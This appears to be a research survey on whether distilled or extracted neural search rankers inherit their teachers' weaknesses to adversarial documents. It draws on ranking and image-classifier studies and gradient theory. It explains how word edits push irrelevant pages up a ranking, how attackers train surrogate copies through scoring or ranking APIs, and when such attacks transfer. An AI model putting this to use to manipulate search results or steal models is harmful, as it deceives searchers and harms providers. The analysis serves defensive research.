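# Whether distilled neural rankers inherit their teachers' adversarial weaknesses, and what this means for model stealing

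## Neural rankers, distillation and model stealing

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores documents for a search query and orders them by score. Web search engines, online shops and question-answering systems use neural rankers to pick the few texts that a person or another program will read. The most accurate rankers are slow and expensive to run, so their owners often use distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In model stealing, also called model extraction, an outsider who can only send queries to a ranker trains a copy of it in much the same way, without permission.

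By changing a few words, a hostile author can produce an adversarial document, one that a neural ranker places far above its real relevance. A student model might inherit its teacher's weaknesses to such documents along with its skill. If so, an owner who distils a ranker would carry its flaws into the new model, and a thief could test edits privately on a stolen copy and submit only those that work.

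### Retrieving and reranking

A large model cannot process every document in a collection for every query, so search systems usually work in two stages. As *MICE* (Vast, Morand and colleagues, 2026) describes, a fast retriever selects a pool of candidates, and a slower reranker then puts them in order. The reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever misses.

Some retrievers, such as those using the long-established BM25 formula, only match words. A dense retriever instead turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding, and stores it in advance. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest stored ones. The score is typically a dot product, which is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

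A reranker reads the query and one document as a single text. The network can therefore relate words in the query to words in the document, and its last layer outputs a single number. Researchers call this design a cross-encoder and the dense retriever a bi-encoder. Almost nothing can be computed in advance for a reranker, because every pairing of query and document is a new input. In *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*, Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020) timed both designs on one query and 1,000 passages. The reranker took 950 milliseconds and the dense retriever 23, but the dense retriever reached only 87% of the reranker's score on nDCG@10, a standard measure of how well the top ten results are ordered.

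Rerankers work on short lists, typically of 20 to 100 documents according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but they are common in commercial use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a large deployment in Walmart's search engine.

### How a small edit lifts a document

Suppose someone searches for "how long to boil an egg" and the retriever passes three documents to the reranker. The scores here are invented.

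| Document | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A: a recipe giving seven minutes for a soft yolk | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B: a note on how long boiled eggs keep in the fridge | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C: an advertisement for steel saucepans | 1.0 | 8.5 |

The advertiser has put the sentence "How long to boil an egg depends on the pan" in front of the advertisement. It doesn't answer the query, but document C now ranks first. The reranker scores each document separately, so A and B keep their scores and C only has to score above 8.0.

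*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang et al., 2022), which copies a ranker in order to attack the original, defines the attacker's goal as reversing the order of two documents' scores. Before the edit, $s(q, d_A) > s(q, d_C)$. After the attacker adds a snippet $t$, $s(q, d_A) < s(q, [t; d_C])$. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2022), which studies attacks that swap words for synonyms, also requires the altered document to stay close in meaning to the original. Its success rate counts any rise in rank, so a climb from 90th place to 89th counts as much as a climb to first. This makes percentages from different attack papers hard to compare.

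Repeating the query is an old spammer's trick and easy to spot. More serious attacks search for wording that a human reader would not notice but that raises a particular network's score. Networks do seem to have weaknesses of this kind. Vast and colleagues blocked a small reranker's direct route from the document's words to the internal token from which it computes its score, along with a few minor routes. The model's average nDCG@10 on unfamiliar kinds of search rose from 44.7 to 50.2. They suspect that the open route had let the model pick up spurious correlations. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the same change improved a second model by only 0.4 points.

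How an attacker finds the wording depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients, and can use them to calculate which changes would raise the score most. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, so they often design the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, and then try the result on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was designed on.

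### What a student copies

In distillation, the owner of a trained teacher runs it over a large set of queries and passages, stores its scores, and trains the student to reproduce them. Raw scores are poor training targets because different kinds of ranker produce scores in different ranges. One may give relevant passages small positive scores while another gives every passage a negative score. The same problem occurs between versions of a commercial product. Pinecone, a database company that hosts rerankers, warns that scores from Cohere's Rerank 4 Fast are not directly comparable with those from Rerank 3.5, although sorting by them works as before.

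Hofstätter and colleagues therefore trained students on differences. For a query $q$, a passage $d^+$ labelled relevant and a passage $d^-$ taken as irrelevant, their loss, called Margin-MSE, compares the student's score gap with the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \Big( \big[M_s(q,d^+) - M_s(q,d^-)\big] - \big[M_t(q,d^+) - M_t(q,d^-)\big] \Big)^2$$

Here $M_s$ is the student's score, $M_t$ is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the $n$ examples in a training batch. The teacher gives documents A and B from the egg query scores of 8.0 and 5.0, a gap of 3.0. An untrained student gives them 0.5 and −1.5, a gap of 2.0. The loss for this example is $(2.0 - 3.0)^2 = 1.0$, and training will push the student to widen its gap. If the student's scores move to 1.0 and −2.0, the loss is zero, though neither score is close to the teacher's.

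The formula no longer includes the human relevance labels. If the teacher scores the passage labelled irrelevant higher, the gap is negative and the student learns the reversed order. Hofstätter and colleagues found such reversals in a few percent of the training data, checked a few dozen by hand, and judged that the teacher was right most of the time. The cases where it was wrong are the most obvious way for a teacher's errors to reach a student. But the training passages are ordinary web text, so Margin-MSE does not directly train the student to agree with the teacher about doctored documents. Whether it agrees anyway has to be tested.

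Other losses use whole lists of candidates. In *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) convert the teacher's scores for each list into probabilities and train the student to match that distribution. The gains in quality are modest. On a public test set of web search queries, a student with half a billion parameters scored 43.5 on MRR@10, which measures how near the top the first relevant result appears, compared with 42.1 for a model of the same size trained only on relevance labels. Distillation did not improve a student as large as its teacher.

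Owners distil rankers mainly to make them faster and cheaper to run. Qin, Liu and Zheng (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uniform-Architecture Knowledge Distillation in Document Ranking*, call distillation a common strategy for cutting the delay that large rankers add to online search. Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Rank-DistiLLM*, distilled a seven-billion-parameter language model that needed 24 seconds and 15.5 gigabytes of memory to rerank 100 passages. Their smaller student needed 0.14 seconds and 1.2 gigabytes. A larger student took 0.22 seconds and roughly matched the teacher's ranking quality.

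### How extraction differs from distillation

An owner who distils a ranker knows how the teacher was built, can feed it the data it was trained on, and can read its exact scores. Outsiders have less to work with. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied commercial embedding models in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, assuming an attacker who did not know the target's architecture, starting weights or training process. They list lower bills, privacy, competitive advantage and the manipulation of search results among the possible motives. Liu and colleagues had still less to work with, since their target returned only an ordered list, which rules out Margin-MSE because it needs scores. They did allow that an attacker might get a small part of the target's training data.

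A student ranker can learn from a teacher without seeing its scores. Schlatt and colleagues used only the order in which their teacher placed the passages. For every pair in which the teacher placed document $i$ above document $j$, the loss adds $\log(1 + \exp(s_j - s_i))$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the student's scores. This term is small when the student agrees with the teacher and grows when it disagrees. Their best students trained first on public relevance labels and then on the teacher's orderings. After training on the labels, students needed orderings for only 10,000 queries to match the teacher. The smaller student did only slightly worse without the labels. However, each list had 50 or 100 passages, and the researchers chose the passages themselves, which few outsiders could do with a web search engine.

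Success at copying is usually a matter of fidelity: how closely the copy's outputs match the original's, whether or not the original is right. Much depends on what the API, the interface through which programs send their requests, gives back. From most to least, a service may reveal:

1. Embeddings. The service in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide returns the whole vector for any text, by default 1,536 numbers from the smaller model and 3,072 from the larger. Whoever holds the vectors can calculate every score at home. A thousand queries and a thousand documents take 2,000 embeddings and yield a million scores.
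2. Scores. The reranking service in Cohere's *Rerank API (v2)* takes a query and a list of texts and returns a relevance score for each. In a sample response that Cohere publishes, the top two of five texts score 0.943 and 0.622, and the difference of 0.321 is just what Margin-MSE needs. The caller supplies the texts, so an attacker can also score an altered document directly. For version 5 models and later, the service can even return the spans of text that contributed to a document's rank.
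3. An ordered list. Perplexity sells access to a search service that returns ranked results. The fields for each result in TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, the guide to a software library that connects to it, are a title, an address, a snippet and dates, with no score. A list of $n$ results still gives $n(n-1)/2$ ordered pairs to train on, or 4,950 pairs from 100 results.
4. The top few results. Google's reference page for its Custom Search service sets a default of ten results a page and a ceiling of 100 for any query. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* no longer accepts new customers and will close on January 1, 2027.

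Ten results give only 45 pairs of documents to compare, all of which the system already rates highly. An outsider therefore learns little about how the ranker treats poorly rated documents, which most attackers' own pages are at first. A web search engine's results may also reflect its retriever and filters, so a model that reproduces them is not necessarily a copy of the reranker.

### Three questions and the control they need

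When people say that a distilled ranker "inherits" its teacher's weaknesses, they may mean that attacks designed on the teacher fool the student, that attacks designed on the student fool the teacher, or that the student is easier to fool than other models. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Attack transfer from teacher to student matters most to the student's owner. A company that distilled an open model, for example, wants to know whether a published attack on that model also works on its own product. A thief needs attacks to transfer from student to teacher. The transfer rates in the two directions may well differ, since the smaller model may miss wording that only the larger one responds to, or have weaknesses that the teacher lacks. A student may also be fragile in general, which has no direct connection with its teacher. If it fell for 60% of the attacks designed on its teacher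 and also for 60% of those designed on an unrelated ranker, its weakness would be general rather than inherited.

All three need a comparison with an independent model, one trained for the same task without the teacher's outputs.

| Question | Attack designed on | Tested on | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attacks on the teacher fool the student? | Teacher | Student | Same attacks, tested on an independent model |
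| Do attacks on the student fool the teacher? | Student | Teacher | Attacks designed on an independent model, tested on the teacher |
| Is the student more fragile in general? | Student | Student | Attacks designed and tested on an independent model |

Without the control, a high rate of transfer means little, because rankers have much in common even when none was copied from another. Many start from the same few pretrained language models and train on the same public collection of web queries. Nearly all of them rank a document higher if it repeats the query, so the saucepan advertisement would probably rise in most of their rankings.

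Teacher-specific transfer is how much more often attacks transfer between a teacher and its student than between the teacher and an independent model. Suppose that 60% of the attacks designed on a teacher also fool its student, and 45% fool an independent model. The teacher-specific transfer is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. The other 45 points would have occurred without distillation. In the opposite direction, teacher-specific transfer is the share of the student's attacks that fool the teacher minus the share of an independent model's attacks that fool the teacher.

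The reliability of this estimate depends on how closely the student and the control match. If the control is larger or better trained than the student, it may resist attacks for that reason alone, and the 15 points will overstate the inherited weakness. Xu and colleagues ran no attacks, but they trained suitable pairs of models. For each model size, they trained one reranker on the teacher's scores and another on relevance labels, using the same starting weights, queries and passages. If an attack worked more often on the distilled reranker in such a pair, the teacher's scores would probably be the cause.

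In experiments on model stealing, the sensible control is instead the best freely downloadable ranker. If attacks designed on that model fool the target as often as attacks designed on a stolen copy, stealing gives the attacker no advantage, and a provider cannot stop the attacks by preventing copying.

A 15-point gap also has to be measured on enough documents. If the attacks on each model are treated as separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points with 100 attacks per model and about 4 points with 1,000. Independent models trained from different random starts will not all fall for the same attacks, so a single one is a weak control.

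## Theory: when a copied model should share weaknesses

Distillation trains the student on ordinary text, so whether it should fall for the same adversarial documents as its teacher depends on how much a ranker's behaviour on ordinary documents determines its behaviour on doctored ones. One mathematical argument suggests that a good enough copy must share the original's weaknesses, but a simple counterexample shows that a copy can look perfect on ordinary text without sharing them.

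### What an ordering reveals

For a fixed query, each document can be represented as a point in a high-dimensional space, given by the vectors that the network reads in place of words. Documents that the ranker scores equally lie on the same level set, which is like a contour line on a map. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, at right angles to the level set. Attackers with white-box access follow the gradient when they choose their edits.

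Now suppose that a student puts all the documents near some starting point in the same order as its teacher, ties included. Documents that tie for the teacher also tie for the student, so the two landscapes have the same contours. Both gradients are at right angles to the same contour and so lie along the same line. They also point the same way along it, because whatever raises the teacher's score raises the student's. In symbols, the student's score $s_S$ is an increasing function $\phi$ of the teacher's score $s_T$, and the chain rule gives

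$$\nabla s_S = \phi'(s_T)\,\nabla s_T, \qquad \phi'(s_T) \ge 0$$

The argument assumes that both scores vary smoothly and have nonzero gradients. The scores can have different ranges, such as 0 to 1 for the student and −10 to 10 for the teacher.

So even a service that returns only an ordered list reveals information about its weak directions. If an attacker submits two slightly different versions of a document, $x+u$ and $x+v$, and the version with $v$ ranks higher, then $\nabla s_T \cdot (v-u)$ is probably positive. That comparison rules out half of the gradient's possible directions, and further comparisons narrow them down. The attacker has to compare variants of the same document, because a ranking of ten unrelated web pages gives very little of this local information.

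### How much of an attack carries over

An attack can transfer even when the two models' gradients only partly agree. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) calculates how much of the attack's effect carries over in that case. The calculation uses classifier losses, but the same steps apply to ranking scores.

The attacker moves the document a distance $e$ along the surrogate's gradient, so the edit is $\delta = e\,\nabla s_S / \|\nabla s_S\|$. For a small edit, the target's score changes by roughly the dot product of the edit and the target's own gradient:

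$$\Delta s_T \approx \delta \cdot \nabla s_T = e\,\|\nabla s_T\| \cos\theta$$

Here $\|\nabla s_T\|$ is the length of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient, whose length cancels out.

Suppose a page needs 1.0 more points to reach first place, the attacker can take a step of at most 0.5, and the target's gradient has a norm of 4. An attacker with white-box access to the target would gain 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 points. With a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, the attacker would gain 0.6 points and fail, while a cosine of 0.6 would give 1.2 points, which is enough. The attack needs a cosine of at least 0.5 to succeed. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for a word's vector, typically have a cosine of about 0.04, which would gain less than 0.1 points.

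The cosine is also the share of the white-box gain that the attacker keeps. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure of transfer built on much the same ratio, which compares the damage from an attack designed on a surrogate with the damage from one designed on the target. The more common measure, the fooling rate, is the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that also fool the target. It mixes the cosine with the steepness of the target's gradient. A target with a steep gradient is vulnerable to attacks from many surrogates, so a student that is often fooled by attacks designed on its teacher may simply have a steep gradient. For inheritance, the part that matters is the cosine, which copying can raise.

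Models can have well-aligned gradients without copying, though. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a different 5,900 for each surrogate, and never queried the targets. When a surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, attacks transferred from it came closer to doing as much damage as white-box attacks.

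The formula is only an approximation, and it is less reliable for text because replacing a word changes its vector in a single jump. The size of the error depends on how smooth the target is. If the target's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $\beta e^2/2$. With $\beta = 4$ and the step of 0.5, the error is at most 0.5 points, so the predicted gain of 1.2 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7, and the attack might fail.

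*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates an upper bound on transfer that Yang and colleagues derived in 2021. The bound depends on the same quantities: the size of the gradients, their similarity and the smoothness of the models. The similarity $S$ enters through the factor $1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$, and a larger factor gives a higher bound. The factor is 2 for gradients that point the same way, 1.71 for gradients at right angles and 1 for opposite ones, so the bound falls slowly as two models diverge. Because it is only an upper bound, it can't show that a copy will share any particular weakness.

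### Two rankers that agree on every real document

Suppose the teacher and student both use three features to rank pages for the egg query. $w$ measures how well a page matches the query, $g$ measures the page's general quality, and $z$ counts a certain invisible character that no natural page contains. The teacher's score is $2w + g - 3z$ and the student's is $2w + g + 3z$.

| Document | $w$ | $g$ | $z$ | Teacher's score | Student's score |
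|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recipe | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: note on keeping eggs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C: saucepan advertisement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C with three invisible characters | 0 | 1 | 3 | −8 | 10 |

On natural pages the student's fidelity is perfect and its distillation loss is zero. A thief who studies the student will find that the invisible character moves the advertisement to first place, but the same edit leaves it last on the teacher. The cosine between the two gradients is (4 + 1 − 9)/14, or −0.29. This is consistent with the argument about contours, which applies only when the rankers agree on every nearby document, including those with invisible characters.

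Ordinary training can produce such a pair. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved what a linear student learns from a linear teacher. Each training step moves the student's weights only in directions that the training examples cover. If the student starts with all its weights at zero, it ends with the part of the teacher's weights that lies in those directions, and with nothing elsewhere. In the egg example its weight on $z$ would stay at zero, so it would ignore the invisible character altogether. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the result for a student that starts from any weights $w_0$:

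$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X\,(w_* - w_0)$$

Here $w_*$ is the teacher's weights, and $P_X$ keeps only the part of the gap that the data cover. If a student's weight on $z$ starts at +3, it stays at +3 however many natural pages the student trains on.

Phuong and Lampert showed that a linear student recovers its teacher exactly from as many training examples as there are features, provided the examples vary in every direction. A thief with access to a scoring API could submit one page with an invisible character and learn the teacher's weight on that character. But a real network may respond to an enormous number of features that the thief's examples don't cover, and the thief doesn't know which ones to test.

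Something similar happens in simple neural networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied two-layer networks whose training data leave some directions unused. In those directions the first layer keeps its random starting weights, which make the output change sharply. If half of the directions are unused, there are many of them, and half of the neurons respond to an input, the gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a norm of at least 0.35. Small edits in these directions can flip the network's answer, and the same edit can work on many inputs. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, reduces the problem.

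Two networks with different random starts have unrelated leftovers, so there is no reason to expect these attacks to transfer between them. But the proof covers only data that lie exactly in a flat subspace and networks that train only their first layer. Rankers usually start from weights pretrained on huge amounts of text, so their leftovers are not random and are often shared between models.

### Why two models might share a weakness

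Researchers have proposed several explanations for why transfer is nevertheless common. These explanations can be tested because they lead to different expectations for an independent model.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, argue that a student copies its teacher's decision boundary, the line where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. A label shows only which side of the line an example is on, while the teacher's confidence also shows roughly how far away the line is. Many lines put a handful of examples on the correct sides, but few are also the correct distance from every example. For a linear classifier with $m$ features, the teacher's confidence on $m+1$ suitably varied examples is enough to determine its line exactly. On this account, an attack on the teacher should fool the student more often than it fools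 an independent model, as Ojha and colleagues found in most of their tests on image classifiers. The gaps between a teacher's document scores should constrain a student ranker in the same way, but only in directions that the training documents cover.

A different explanation is that the weakness comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted edit to each example. Some useful features are fragile, meaning that they help on ordinary data but a small edit can reverse them. In search, a phrase like "in three easy steps" might be more common on relevant pages, but anyone can paste it into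 an irrelevant one. Training rewards a model for using such features because they improve its accuracy.

To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that a standard classifier mistook each for another class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a human, every new label looked wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% after normal training. When they trained five network designs on a similar set, the designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by attacks built against the original model. If shared fragile features explain most transfer, attacks should work almost as well on an independent model trained on similar data as on a copy, so a thief would gain little by copying.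 These features can't explain every attack, because Preetum Nakkiran, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed attacks that do not exploit them and do not transfer.

For linear classifiers there is a proof that independent models must have some weakness in common. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, start from the classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. Its weights $w^*$ are a sum of training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and non-negative coefficients $\alpha_i$, where the $\alpha_i y_i$ add up to zero. For any other classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ that gets all the training examples right,

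$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

Every term with a non-zero coefficient is positive because the classifier is right about that example. So $w^*$ has a positive cosine with every such classifier, and a large enough step along it fools them all. Similarly, the egg rankers' gradients point away from each other overall, but both have a cosine of 0.60 with the direction that improves only query match and quality. Repeating the query moves roughly in that direction.

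Models may also share weaknesses because they started from the same pretrained weights. If further training leaves some of those weights almost unchanged, two rankers built on the same language model will keep any weaknesses those weights cause, whether or not one copied the other. An independent model would then share the weakness if and only if it started from the same pretrained weights.

Imitation from a shared start may add something more. Cloud and colleagues proved in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that it can pull a student towards its teacher even when the training examples have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Suppose both models begin with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, that lowers some loss. Let $J(x)$ describe how the model's output for input $x$ responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output has then moved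 by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its step $\Delta_S$ is proportional to the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta_T$, and therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The student's step never goes against the teacher's. Unless the dot product of the two steps is exactly zero, the student's step also lowers the loss the teacher was reducing. The theorem gives no reason to expect this of an independent model, or of a student that starts from different weights than the teacher.

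The guarantee holds only under strict conditions, and real distillation takes thousands of steps, which move both models far from their common start. The guarantee also applies only to the teacher's overall loss, so the student may not inherit every quirk. In the egg example, training on natural pages would still leave the student's weight on the invisible character unchanged. Deep networks do not separate features this cleanly, so whether their students inherit such quirks is a question for experiments.

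These explanations predict different patterns when someone designs attacks on a teacher and tries them on other models:

| Explanation | Distilled student | Independent model, same start as teacher | Independent model, different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student copies the teacher's boundary | High transfer | Lower | Lower |
| Similar data teach the same fragile features | High | High | High |
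| Training leaves pretrained weights unchanged | High if it shares the teacher's start | High | Lower |
| Imitation from a shared start carries quirks over | High if it shares the teacher's start | Lower | Lower |

Teacher-specific transfer would be expected whether the student copies the teacher's boundaries or imitates a teacher that shares its starting weights. Distilling a student from different starting weights would help distinguish these two explanations. Xu and colleagues trained matched pairs in which both models began from the same weights, so comparing the models in a pair would cancel out much of the pretrained weights' own contribution.

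### Surrogates that attack every model better

A student can also be a good surrogate for reasons unrelated to its particular teacher. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler classifiers, with stronger limits on their weights, usually made better surrogates. Attacks designed on a model with a jagged loss surface tend to exploit bumps that other models don't have. Distillation may make that surface smoother. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that after a surrogate was aligned with a second model, it had smaller gradients and a flatter loss surface, and its attacks transferred better. The paper connects this change to earlier findings that training on soft labels (probabilities instead of single correct answers) smooths a model.

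*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives a bound that separates the two effects. One term measures how flat the surrogate's loss is around the adversarial example, and another is the largest gap between that loss and the target's in the same neighbourhood. Flatness can improve transfer to any target, while copying a model should reduce the gap for that model, provided the copy still matches it near adversarial examples.

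This complicates the test for a stolen ranker. If attacks designed on a student fool the teacher more often than attacks designed on an independent model, the student may share the teacher's weaknesses, or it may just be smoother. Trying both sets of attacks on an unrelated third ranker would help to distinguish these explanations. If the student's attacks also work better on that ranker, the student is probably a better surrogate in general.

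Robustness may matter as well as smoothness, though the evidence is mixed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resist white-box attacks and uses one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With about ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance, so these results are only weak evidence that robustness makes no difference.

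Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target are similarly robust. Against a highly robust image classifier, one attack succeeded 0.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2% with a robust one. Against an ordinary target, ordinary surrogates worked better. Djilani and colleagues also list ten theories of transfer and point out that researchers had tested most of them with large edits on poorly defended models. One attack succeeded 87% of the time against an undefended classifier but only 2% against one trained on adversarial examples. Explanations that fit undefended models may therefore not hold for a hardened ranker.

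### Why a student may not inherit the weakness

A small student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, and the distillation loss barely penalises it for missing a quirk that shows up in one document in a million. The difference in size may also make attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. Charles and colleagues proved that certain attacks on two-layer networks also fool linear classifiers, while attacks on linear classifiers need not fool the networks. They suggest that attacks transfer more easily from a complicated model to a simple one. That would favour transfer from teacher to student, which threatens the student's owner, over transfer from student to teacher, which a model thief needs. But Demontis and colleagues found an advantage for simple surrogates, which would favour transfer from student to teacher. Theory doesn't establish which effect is larger for rankers.

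Differences in architecture can also keep a student from inheriting its teacher's weaknesses. If a reranker scores documents too highly for repeating the query's exact word order, a dense retriever distilled from it may be unable to copy that weakness, because it represents each text as a single vector. In image classification, Ojha and colleagues had trouble transferring properties from a transformer teacher to a convolutional student.

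Many students don't match their teachers closely even on ordinary data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled classifiers that sort photographs into 100 classes. Their most faithful student gave the same answer as its teacher, a group of five networks, on 86% of test images. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much. Two accurate models agree on most images because both are right, so little of the 86% agreement is specific to the teacher.

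Stanton and colleagues found that fidelity was low mainly because training got stuck in poor solutions. Lack of capacity was not the main cause, since fidelity stayed low when student and teacher had the same architecture. Nor was a shortage of examples, since students failed to match their teachers even on the data they trained on. One small network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When the researchers started the student from a blend with 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but an outsider has no access to those weights.

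Stanton and colleagues found that starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not increase their agreement on test images. Agreement was 77.1%, against 77.2% from random weights, although the networks' internal activity became slightly more similar. This is the situation closest to the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, but the result doesn't refute the theorem because full training breaks its conditions. The study also measured agreement on ordinary images, not on attacks. Still, the result suggests that shared initial weights have less effect in practice than in theory.

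A copy with low fidelity can also inherit weaknesses. In the worked example, an attack needed a cosine of only 0.5 to transfer, and two models could have that cosine while disagreeing about many ordinary documents. The egg rankers had a negative cosine even though they agreed about every ordinary document. To find out whether a copy shares the original's weaknesses, a provider or a thief therefore has to compare the two on doctored documents.

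### Attackers with more computing power

Some recent theory bears on whether an attacker needs a copy at all. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study attacks that fool every model below a certain size, using inputs that those models can't distinguish from natural ones. Size here means the size of the circuit that carries out the computation. They proved that for any classification task a modest circuit can learn, there is either an attacker of size about $S$ that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or both.

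The result doesn't extend to every task. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task, in which a question can have many valid answers, that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. Their construction relies on both standard and more advanced cryptographic assumptions.

A universal attack would make model stealing unnecessary, since it would work on both the provider's ranker and any copy. But the attacker would need vastly more computing power than the search provider, and in practice the provider usually has more. The proof does not establish whether the attack or the defence exists for search ranking.

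## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

Most controlled tests of inheritance use classifiers, models that choose one label for an image or a text. Researchers can train dozens of small classifiers, some on a teacher's outputs and some on the correct labels, and can easily tell whether an attack changes the label. In these experiments, students pick up some of their teachers' particular weaknesses, but the extra transfer is usually small compared with the transfer that happens without any copying. In nearly all the careful tests, researchers build attacks on the teacher and try them on the student, while a thief needs attacks built on the student to work on the teacher.

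### Trying a teacher's attacks on its students

In 2022 Ojha and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. For each teacher, they trained students to imitate it and independent students of the same design using only the correct labels. They altered 5,000 test photographs with a white-box attack that takes five small steps along the teacher's gradient. About 85% fooled the teacher, and they showed only those to the students.

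Some students learned to match the teacher's class probabilities, and others learned to match its features in a middle layer. A third group learned by a contrastive method, which makes the teacher's and student's features more similar for the same image and less similar for images of different classes. ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each student.

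| Teacher and student | Attack designed on | Independent student | Matching probabilities | Matching middle layer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | Teacher | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19, VGG11 | Teacher | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19, ResNet18 | Teacher | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT, ResNet18 | Teacher | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19, VGG11 | An unrelated ResNet18 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

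With ResNet50 as the teacher, teacher-specific transfer is 4 to 8 percentage points. The independent student's 44.2 is 85% of the 52.0 total. With VGG19 as the teacher, teacher-specific transfer is 7 to 18 points. Each comparison uses more than 4,000 images, so image sampling alone would rarely produce a gap above about two points. However, each figure averages only two students, and both had the same teacher.

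The comparison with the independent student rules out the possibility that the teacher's attacks work on any network of that design, but it doesn't show whether distilled students are easier to fool with any attack. Ojha and colleagues therefore attacked the same VGG11 students with images designed to fool a ResNet18 that had not taught any of them. The gap between the distilled and independent students shrank to less than two points, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general.

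The same figures suggest that an attacker might gain little from the connection between teacher and student. Adversarial images made with the unrelated ResNet18 fooled the independent VGG11 more often than those made with the teacher, VGG19. ResNet18's images also fooled two of the three kinds of distilled student about as often as VGG19's did. Only the students trained to match VGG19's middle layer were clearly more vulnerable to VGG19's images than to ResNet18's.

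The ResNet18 students distilled from the vision transformer had transfer rates within two points of the independent student's. Their accuracy rose slightly, so they had learned something from the transformer, but they had not picked up its weaknesses. Distillation therefore does not raise the transfer rate with every teacher. The transformer's share of the training loss was large enough to have an effect. For the students that matched probabilities, its outputs had a weight of 0.2 against 1.0 for the correct labels, while VGG19's outputs had a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 and still raised a ResNet18's transfer rate by 7 points.

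Distilled students might also resemble their teacher only because both are accurate. To check this, Ojha and colleagues chose settings in which distillation barely improved a ResNet18's accuracy. The distilled students still misclassified more of the adversarial images made to fool the ResNet50 than the independently trained student did. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, where teacher-specific transfer ranged from 7 to 31 points across three pairs of networks.

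ResNet50 and ResNet18 have different shapes and can't start from the same weights, so imitation from shared starting weights cannot explain the gap between the distilled and independent students. These results better fit the explanation that attacks transfer because the student copies its teacher's decision boundary, though the transformer result suggests that the student must be able to learn a similar boundary.

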